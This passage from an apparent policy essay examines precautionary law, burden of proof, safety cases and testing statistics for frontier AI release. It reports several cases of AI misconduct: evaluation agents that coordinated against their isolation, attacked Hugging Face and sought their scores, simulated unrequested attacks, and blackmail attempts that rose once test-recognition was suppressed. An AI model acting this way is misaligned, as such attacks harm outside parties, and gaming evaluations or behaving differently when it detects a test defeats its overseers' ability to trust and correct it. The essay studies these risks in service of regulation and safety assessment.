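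Jacqueline Peel, an Australian legal scholar, argued after *Telstra* that the plausibility requirement repeats the failing the precautionary principle was meant to correct. Conventional regulators had waited for scientific support and missed harms that nobody expected. She also objected to separating the threat from the uncertainty, as though people could measure each one separately, and thought a community could rationally refuse a risk that scientists have not shown to be plausible. Preston, defending his own judgment, replied that the statute plainly contains both conditions. He also asked what anyone could do about a scientifically unknown threat, short of banning everything.

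His reply works well for phone masts but less well for AI. An AI developer can take precautions against harms that nobody has named by releasing a model in a form that can be withdrawn. Such harms are also more likely with AI, since models sometimes gain abilities that their makers did not predict. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues on this basis that lawmakers should prepare for rare AI disasters, especially as companies do not bear the harms that spread across society. But he borrows the term "black swan" from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who applies it to events that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to. A danger that fitted this description could not pass de Sadeleer's test. It may justify general preparation, but it is a poor reason for holding back one model and releasing another.

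### Biological misuse

The tests in *Telstra* and *Pfizer* are a good way to sort the evidence, although neither case governs the release of AI models. Each danger is best considered separately, because we can learn little about epidemics from good evidence about hacking.

If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, the damage would be serious by any of Preston's factors. It could cross borders and last for years, and the deaths would be irreversible. The dispute is over whether a model adds enough to the existing danger.

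Several developers could not rule this out in 2025, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because it describes the limits of their tests. A regulator relying on it alone would come close to acting on conjecture, which *Pfizer* excludes. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds positive evidence that general-purpose models can give expert-level laboratory instructions.

Sceptics answer that a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a chatbot supplies directly. The report accepts that researchers find it hard to tell how much these obstacles still hinder attackers. The objection is reasonable against any confident forecast, but it is weaker against the threat condition, because when the possible damage is this grave, the evidence only has to show that the danger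 is plausible.

Both conditions seem to hold for the most capable models. They would not hold for a model with far less biological knowledge, however little anyone understood about how it worked. This lack of understanding matters little here, because the main concern is what information people can get from the model.

### Autonomous cyber attack

The evidence on cyber attacks is stronger because of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that a group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out. An agent here is a model that can take a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one.

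In August, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which describes about 1,200 agents taking part in an evaluation of their cyber skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

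The UK AI Security Institute has since found similar behaviour under controlled conditions, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

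A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still find them much less alarming than the headlines. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking, so their hacking is hardly surprising. They reached a real company because people had failed to isolate the test properly, which is an ordinary engineering fault. Looking for a way to the score instead of doing the task is a familiar problem in machine learning and does not require hostility to people. About 500 of the agents did not join in. Most importantly, the attack came from a company's internal test, so it shows how badly one developer contained an experiment but little about what a released model would do with its filters on. The institute's test involved no real system, and the model failed to complete such an attack in about seven runs out of ten.

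The incident is poor evidence that AI models want to harm anyone, and it would be unfair to judge a filtered public service by a test without filters. But the faulty isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they attacked it without being told to. Customers who give agents access to their own networks may also isolate them less carefully than a laboratory does. And if a company publishes a model's weights, some people will use the model under conditions close to those of a test with the company's filters switched off.

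It is unclear whether the damage would be serious. A break-in at a technology company is much less serious than a power cut across a region, and the evidence for damage on that scale is extrapolated from what the agents did. Under Preston's scheme, unauthorised intrusions like those that have already occurred call for prevention, because they are known to be possible. The precautionary principle is needed for larger attacks, which are plausible but uncertain in size. The smaller harm alone could justify a hosting company tightening its security, but a regulator who wanted to stop a release would probably have to argue from the larger one.

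### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The harm could be as severe as any, and by definition it would be very hard to reverse. The evidence for this risk is weaker than for hacking. The report, which came out before the attack on Hugging Face, found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

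The July attack is also relevant to this danger. OpenAI apparently did not know for several days that its own agents were responsible, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it. The agents also coordinated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. People worried about loss of control have long predicted both problems.

But the same events also count against the more dramatic predictions. OpenAI identified the agents and moved to contain them, so people did have a way to regain control. METR's explanation, that the agents were looking for information about their score, does not require them to have had any plan beyond the test. Whether people see July's events as an early stage of disaster or as a badly run exercise will depend on whether they already expected disaster. Both sides expected agents to exploit weak supervision, so the incident cannot settle their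 disagreement about what more capable agents would do under good supervision.

The threat is probably plausible enough to meet de Sadeleer's test, because the hypothesis has a worked-out theoretical basis, the support of part of the scientific community, and now some observations that fit it. It might well fail under the South Australian reading, which requires likelihood. *Pfizer* is harder to apply. The result would depend on whether a court regarded behaviour in tests and one contained incident as scientific support for the much larger danger, or as a starting point for conjecture.

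The uncertainty condition is easily met. Not knowing how a model works also matters much more here than a similar gap does in biology, because the danger depends on what the model would do when it does not detect a test. Researchers might be able to determine that if they could read its mechanisms reliably. Preston's factors include the chance of reducing the uncertainty within a reasonable time, and there is no agreement on how likely that is.

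### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have had much the same argument about AI legislation in general, under the name "evidence-based AI policy". They disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts, and who should produce it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) against requiring too much evidence before regulating AI. Some risks are harder to study than others, and a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect those risks, regardless of their size. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They mainly propose that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would serve this aim.

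The history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, particularly if it controls access to the model and the test results. But it does not prove that any particular demand for evidence is dishonest. Tobacco companies were wrong because smoking did cause cancer, and many other warnings have not held up, including the one in Cheltenham, which failed in court.

Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), want policy to be informed by scientific understanding and systematic analysis rather than hype. They want governments to use policy to speed up the production of evidence rather than wait for it. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure from companies and protecting independent researchers who look for faults.

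The two groups therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, and both would support rules that make developers test and disclose. They differ in emphasis, which matters most when a government is considering stricter measures than disclosure. Casper and his co-authors worry more about harm that may occur before researchers have finished collecting data, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about laws that rest on a mistaken view of the risk.

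Some of this disagreement goes away if the evidence required depends on the proposed measure as well as the harm. A duty to test a model and publish the results is a fairly small burden and produces the missing evidence, so a plausible threat should be enough to justify it. A ban on release is a much larger burden and may produce no evidence, so a government should have stronger evidence before imposing one. For cyber attacks, such evidence now includes measured abilities and recorded intrusions. It would be harder to assemble for loss of control.

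## Reversing the burden of proof

Regulators rarely have the evidence needed to ban the release of an AI model, because the company has the model, the test records and the engineers. Many precautionary laws deal with this kind of problem by shifting the burden of proof from the regulator to the company.

### Producing evidence, persuading and the standard of proof

"Burden of proof" covers two duties that are easy to confuse. A party with the duty to produce evidence must present enough to make the question worth deciding. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the decision-maker is still unsure after hearing everything.

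Suppose a tenant sues her landlord over a damp flat. She has to produce evidence, such as photographs of the mould. If the photographs are convincing, the landlord will probably lose unless he produces a surveyor's report, so the duty to produce evidence has moved to him. But if the judge reads everything and still cannot tell whether the water came through the roof or from the tenant's laundry, the tenant loses, because she made the claim and the duty to persuade stayed with her throughout.

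The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. In most civil cases, the party with the burden only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for example when deciding whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital.

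A law on AI could separately set who must produce evidence, who must persuade, and how strong the showing must be. It could make a company hand over its test results but leave the regulator to persuade a court that the model is dangerous, or it could make the company do the persuading, but only to a modest standard. The rule "hold unless shown safe" specifies who has to persuade, but not what counts as safe or how strong the showing must be. A company would probably care more about those last two.

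Lawmakers often place the burden of proof on whoever has better access to the facts. That is a good reason to make an AI company produce its test records, which nobody else has, but a poor reason to make it persuade a regulator about the model's internal mechanisms, which the company doesn't understand either. A better argument for that second requirement is that the company chose to build the model and expects to profit from it, so it should bear the loss when nobody knows the answer. But part of that loss would fall on people who would have benefited from the model and had no say in how the company built it.

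### Approval before sale

The clearest reversal is prior authorisation, which bars the sale of a product until an authority approves it. The European Commission gives medicines, pesticides and food additives as examples. Legislators treat these products as hazardous until the companies that want to sell them have done the scientific work to show otherwise. The authorities may not permit a product's use while nobody can evaluate the risk to health with sufficient certainty, except for tests in exceptional cases. A similar exception for AI would let selected testers use a model that was not approved for the public.

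For most other products, a consumer group, a private citizen or a public authority may have to show that the product is dangerous. The Commission accepts that a precautionary measure can sometimes move this burden to the producer, but says this "cannot be made a general rule". It wants legislators to decide case by case while they wait for better data, and to give companies with a financial interest in the product the chance to fund the research voluntarily.

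Under this approach, a legislature could reverse the burden only for a class of AI models that it had reason to treat as hazardous in advance. Pesticides are easy to classify this way because their purpose is to kill living things. For AI, the class might consist of models that give expert-level laboratory instructions.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, uses a lighter form of reversal for most substances. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties before selling it. From ten tonnes a year, the company must also assess the substance's safety. Under the older rules, companies could keep selling the about 100,000 substances on the market before September 1981, mostly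 without new tests, and the authorities had to work out which were dangerous.

Registration is much less than approval, because the agency first checks only whether the file is complete, not whether the data are good, and later examines only some files in depth. If the authorities want to restrict a substance, they generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies have to apply for permission to use substances on a much shorter list of especially worrying ones. An applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. REACH therefore requires nearly the whole industry to produce evidence, but only companies that want to use the listed substances have to persuade the authorities.

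An AI company could comply with a rule like Article 5 without understanding its model. It would run the prescribed tests, submit the results and start selling the model. The rule would become a ban only if it required an explanation of the model's internal mechanisms that nobody can write. Its main weakness would be that a regulator that checks only for completeness could have to accept hundreds of pages of poor tests.

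### The shift in *Telstra* and its limits

In *Telstra*, the case about phone antennas, the burden moves to the developer only once a project meets both of Preston's conditions, the threat and the uncertainty. The developer must then show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. Preston reasoned that by the time somebody has proved the harm, it may be too late or too expensive to change course. The antennas posed no such threat, so Telstra did not bear this burden.

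The opponents of a project must therefore first show that a threat exists. Cole, writing on the precautionary principle in Australian and Indian courts, records a suggestion that they must prove this on the balance of probabilities. They would need to show that there is probably a real threat of disaster, but not that the disaster itself will probably happen, so good evidence of a one in a hundred chance could be enough.

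In a dispute over tuna farming, a South Australian court said a developer should then bring evidence, including scientific evidence "with its limitations" and evidence about how the developer will manage the project. An AI company could likewise bring evidence about its safeguards as well as the model itself.

Jacqueline Peel objected that this reversal is divisive because it suggests that a developer must prove that there is no risk. She also found it too stark for an authority to assume that the threat is real. She argued that the authority should only have to compare the options, weighting each possible consequence by its probability.

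Preston replied that the developer need only show that the risk is negligible, and that a "zero risk precautionary standard is inappropriate". A developer can often go ahead after taking proportionate precautions. Even a developer that fails to meet the burden of proof does not automatically lose its permission. The authority must assume that the serious damage will occur, but it then weighs that damage against social and economic considerations and need not give it overriding weight.

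This is a good answer for an ordinary building project. A council can assume that a new harbour will destroy a seagrass meadow and still decide that the harbour is worth it. Peel's objection is stronger for AI because the feared damage can be much larger. If a regulator has to assume that a released model will cause a deadly epidemic, hardly any benefit could outweigh that. It would be better for a law on AI to keep the probability of harm in the calculation. The New South Wales statute that Preston quotes does call for "an assessment of the risk-weighted consequences of various options".

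### A presumption after somebody is hurt

Lawmakers can also ease the burden of proof for victims who claim compensation after a harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does this for products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Normally the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may then rebut the presumption.

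The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions a causal link that the victim could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". Without the presumption, a company could defeat her claim by relying on her inability to explain a system that it can't explain either. But even when the technology is complex, someone must offer evidence of a defect or a threat before the company has to answer, both under this directive and in *Telstra*.

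The same gap in knowledge could help the manufacturer in another way. Article 11 generally excuses a manufacturer that proves no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer might argue that no known method could have found the fault inside its model, and the victim could answer that ordinary testing would have revealed it. Courts will have to decide how to treat these arguments, and their decisions will affect how much developers gain from looking for faults.

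When the potential harm is enormous, liability after the event is a poor substitute for a decision before release. The directive compensates individuals for injuries and certain losses of property and data, but no company could compensate all the victims of a worldwide epidemic, and compensation would not help those who died. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exclusion may cover some models with downloadable weights.

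### When the burden changes the decision

A simple calculation shows when it matters who has to persuade. Let *G* be the net benefit of releasing a model, leaving aside any catastrophe, *L* the cost of a catastrophe and *p* the probability that release causes one. On average, release is worth

*G* − *p* × *L*,

which is positive if *p* < *G* / *L*. This is the earlier formula for precautions seen from the other side, since the cost of holding the model back is the benefit that people would lose.

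Suppose, with invented figures, that *G* is $10 billion and *L* is $10 trillion. The limit is then 10 billion divided by 10 trillion, or 0.1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average loss | Average result of release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | Gain of $9 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | Neither gain nor loss |
| 1% | $100 billion | Loss of $90 billion |

Suppose the evidence places *p* only somewhere between 0.01% and 1%. The company cannot show that the probability is below 0.1%, and the regulator cannot show that it is above. With the same evidence, the company releases the model if the regulator has to persuade, and keeps it back if the company has to. The average result could differ by up to $99 billion depending on where *p* falls in that range, which nobody can narrow down.

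The burden of proof matters only if the range for *p* includes the limit. If the range were 0.001% to 0.05%, release would be worthwhile no matter who had to make the case, and at 0.5% to 5% it would not be. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p* for the most capable models, so the range will often be wide enough to include the limit.

An economist might reply that a regulator doesn't need a burden of proof here, because it can average the possible values of the probability. Suppose these range from 0.01% to 1% and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the probability is equally likely to be above or below the limit of 0.1%. The average is then about 0.21%, more than twice the limit, and the regulator should hold the model back. A judge who asked only whether the probability is more likely than not to be below 0.1% would find an exact tie. The average is above the limit because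 the values in the upper half are much larger.

The economist's method is better than the judge's because it accounts for how bad the worst cases are. But its result depends on how likely each part of the range is. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is in the lower half, the average falls to about 0.07%, and release looks worthwhile. The company will favour odds like these and the regulator will not. If neither can justify its choice, the decision again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

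The company's limit also differs from society's. Suppose it would keep $2 billion of the benefit and could lose at most $100 billion, because losing that much would bankrupt it. Release is then worthwhile for the company as long as the probability is below 2%, which is higher than any probability in the range. The company could sincerely believe that it had weighed the danger carefully and still take a risk that is bad for everyone else. This is a strong reason not to let the company decide alone whether it has met the burden of proof.

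### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

A common objection to reversing the burden of proof is that nobody can prove a negative. On this view, a company can never show that its model will not cause a disaster, so requiring it to show safety would in effect ban releasing the model.

The objection is right about proof of zero risk, since no manufacturer could show that a ladder will never hurt anyone. But the official texts don't require such proof. The European Commission says that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk", and Preston rejects a zero-risk standard too. A company that has to prove acceptable risk must show that the probability of serious harm is below some limit, such as the 0.1% in the example. Water companies similarly show that tap water contains less lead than the law allows, without claiming that it contains none.

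A laboratory can measure lead to within a known margin, but there is no agreed method for measuring the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A duty to prove acceptable risk could therefore still stop the release of the most capable models for some years. Meeting the duty is logically possible, but it would require better methods of measurement, which may be developed.

A company can also show more easily that a model cannot do something than that it will not. If a small model fails at every step of planning a cyber attack, even with expert help, the company can argue fairly well that the model poses little danger of that kind. Once a model can carry out the attack, the company has to argue from the model's tendencies or safeguards, and unexplained mechanisms become a much larger problem. Limited access for a few customers will usually be easier to justify than downloadable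 weights.

### Safety cases

AI companies and researchers have taken up the reversed burden of proof mainly through safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note the method's history in safety-critical industries. A safety case must present evidence, such as test results, and explain why it supports the conclusion, so that a reviewer can find any weak step in the argument.

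In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues explicitly proposed putting the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI, who would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms could count, but so could its outputs, how the company trained it, and the company's security and emergency plans. This seems sensible, because a company with little evidence about the mechanisms could try to make up for it with other evidence, and the regulator could decide whether that was enough.

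Anthropic published early sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of a model's safety in the real world was probably impossible, and aimed instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that researchers did not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that regulators would need enough staff and expertise to review the arguments.

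*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such an argument might look like for a model that could cause serious harm. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument has four main claims: the agent has become good at these debates, this skill makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest once in use, and its setting can tolerate a few errors. A sceptic can attack any of these, but the second looks especially hard to establish, since an agent could learn to win debates by a method nobody intended.

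A safety case also has to state what people will use the system for and where. This is manageable for a railway signal, but a frontier model is useful for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The paper also notes that most existing risk-management standards for AI were written for narrower systems, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. A company could write an excellent safety case for an office assistant and learn little about what the same model would do with access to laboratory equipment.

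OpenAI adopted part of this idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company stated that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only that stage of training, not internal or external deployment.

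In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the model would behave as intended. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and from there to outside users, and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also reverses the burden of proof for individual alarms. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

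These are real sacrifices for a company to make, and they make it harder to dismiss safety cases as public relations. But OpenAI writes the argument, chooses most of the evidence and decides whether the case is good enough, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision. In law, a party with the duty to persuade must persuade somebody else. Under OpenAI's process, outsiders cannot even tell how close a decision was.

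OpenAI has not clearly accepted that an outside body should judge whether its models are safe. In September it proposed international safety standards but did not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. This would reverse the burden of proof in principle, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it and what role governments would have. Until that is settled, a company that failed to demonstrate adequate safeguards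 would face no penalty.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a company produces a safety case that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) explains why a regulator should not simply use that number. It is the probability of catastrophe if the company's argument is sound, and arguments about complicated matters are sometimes unsound. The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, but the reasoning applies to any claim that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

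Let *A* mean that the argument is sound and *X* that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second part is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of that. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. These figures are invented too. The calculation is

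0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More precise work on the one in a million would make almost no difference.

The result is still well below the 0.1% limit from the earlier example, so the company could release the model. If the chance of a serious mistake were 10%, the total would be just over 0.1%, and release would no longer be worthwhile. A 10% chance of error is plausible for a long argument in a young field. If a safety case rests on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 19%.

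Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, so even perfect arithmetic would have given them the wrong answer.

This reasoning does not justify blocking every project, even though no argument is certain to be sound, because a mistake in an argument for safety doesn't make the thing itself dangerous. A toaster is harmless even if somebody writes a bad proof that it will not destroy the world. The second part of the formula is large only if there is some reason to expect danger when the argument fails. A regulator would therefore need evidence about what the model can do, which returns to the threat condition from *Telstra*. The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on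 the probability of catastrophe given a failed argument, which is usually a guess.

The formula also shows how a company could strengthen its case. Suppose it has two arguments, each sufficient on its own to support the figure of one in a million, and each with a 1% chance of being unsound. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. With a 1% chance of catastrophe if both fail, the total risk falls to about two in a million. Physicists had a second argument of this kind for the collider, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years.

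AI developers have no such natural record, and their arguments for safety may all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could behave well on ten different sets of them only because it is being tested. Evidence from the model's internal mechanisms could provide a more independent check if researchers can show that their methods for reading those mechanisms are reliable.

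## What can be verified inside a model, and what testing can show

A company that has to persuade a regulator that its model is safe will rely mostly on behavioural tests, because it has little other evidence. Even a perfect test result proves less than people tend to expect, as a short calculation shows.

### What a perfect test result establishes

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request with probability *p*. Testers make *n* such requests, and no answer affects any other. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

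If the testers see no dangerous answer, they can work out how large *p* could be before their result would be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

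Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The model in the earlier example refused hundreds of requests for help with weapons. At 95% confidence, three hundred refusals in a row show only that it would comply with fewer than one such request in a hundred. To show a rate below one in a million, the testers need about three million refusals in a row. If the model complies once, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

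A computer can put three million questions to a model, far more trials than a car maker could run by crashing cars, but making those trials independent is harder. If testers write a thousand requests and have a program reword each one 3,000 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, they have in effect run only a thousand trials. Testers also have to judge three million answers, and a program that does this for them may miss failures. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since ten million requests of this kind would produce about ten dangerous answers.

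Software engineers met the same limit long before anyone built a frontier model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program must run without failing before people can trust it with lives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, they calculated that after *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

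*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To show an even chance of running for a billion hours, the scale civil aviation demands, testers would have to run it without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one computer.

Developers usually repair the faults that testers find, but each repair tends to help less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system would then run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The faults that cause failures most often show up early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years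 of running.

A repair can also create a new fault. This is a greater worry with AI models because developers often repair them by further training, which may change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the original fault. Strictly speaking, the testers should then restart their count from zero.

A company might instead point to its record. Suppose all ten models it has released turned out to be safe enough. If we know nothing else, a formula in the same paper puts the chance that the next one will be too at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Few people would accept the remaining 8% risk if the result could be a catastrophe. The 92% is also optimistic, because it assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and companies build new models largely to make them more capable.

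An observer with a good reason to trust a system in advance needs less testing, but her confidence then rests mostly on that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before she starts. Bridge builders can rely on a theory of steel and add a margin for unusually heavy loads. Software engineers rarely have such grounds for confidence, because software can fail on one odd combination of inputs while handling similar ones correctly. An explanation of a model's internal mechanisms could provide the missing grounds, which is the main statistical argument for seeking such an explanation.

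### Tests that the model recognises

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. With ordinary software, a mismatch usually occurs because the testers did not think of something that customers would do. A frontier model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

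Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it completes three million trials without a failure, only the 300,000 it didn't recognise as tests are evidence about ordinary use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials are no evidence about what it does when it detects no test. Testers rarely know the percentage, so they cannot simply correct for it.

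In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how recognizing a test affected a model's behavior in one case. They placed the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office as an assistant with access to email. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of the runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

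They then looked inside the model for activity associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and removed it while the model was running. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%).

The first set of runs had no failures in 180 trials, so the rule of three puts the rate of blackmail below 1.7%. The rate after the change was about four times that limit, and anyone who applied the rule to the first set alone would have underestimated it.

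The 7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often this model would blackmail people in real offices, because the story is far-fetched and removing part of a model's internal activity may disturb more than its recognition of tests. In the great majority of the altered runs, the model still refused, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. But the experiment shows that a model's good behaviour in tests can depend on recognising the test, and that researchers can sometimes discover this by examining its internal activity.

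### Four kinds of internal verification

"Internal verification" can mean anything from a mathematical proof to a search that found no problems, and people who demand it do not always say which they want.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of a property | The property holds for every input that the proof covers | Whether the property is what people mean by "safe" |
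| A causal account of one behaviour | Which internal mechanisms produce the behaviour in the cases studied | Other behaviours, and other ways of producing the same one |
| A probe that detects a feature | The model's internal activity carries information about a chosen concept | Whether the model uses that information, and anything nobody chose to look for |
| A broad audit that finds nothing wrong | The auditors' methods did not turn up a problem | Problems that those methods miss |

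A model is a very long calculation, so mathematicians could in principle prove things about it, but it is hard to state mathematically what they should prove. "The model never helps anyone make a weapon" is not a mathematical statement, because whether an answer helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar objection to proofs about ordinary software. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. Proofs can also contain mistakes. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

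A law requiring formal proof would stop the release of every frontier model for the foreseeable future, while a company could comply within weeks with a law requiring only an audit. Most current research is on methods between formal proof and an audit.

### How researchers read a model's internal activity

When a model processes a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a pattern in these numbers, which they treat as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, pushes the activations in a different direction from a passage about French grammar. The methods differ mainly in how they find these directions.

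A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept that the researcher has chosen in a model's activations. To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects passages in which the model lies and others in which it tells the truth, records the activations for each, and trains the probe to separate the two sets. Probes take little compute, but as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a probe may detect information that the model encodes and never uses. It may also have learned another difference between the two sets, such as the topic. Because the researcher has to choose the concept first, a probe cannot find a problem that nobody thought of.

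Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that the researcher didn't choose in advance. The researcher trains a second, smaller network to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Because so few are active at once, many of them stand for something recognisable. The researcher then works out what each feature means, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Training the dictionary takes a lot of computation, and a label that fits the twenty strongest examples may not fit the rest. The model may also have concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

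Circuit tracing tries to establish what caused a model's answer. It starts from dictionary features and calculates how much each one contributed to later features and finally to the answer. The result is a diagram, called an attribution graph, of how the model got from a particular question to its answer. This is the closest available thing to the explanation that the company's engineers could not give in the courtroom example. But each graph covers only one prompt, so even a hundred good graphs of harmless answers would not show how the model would produce a harmful one.

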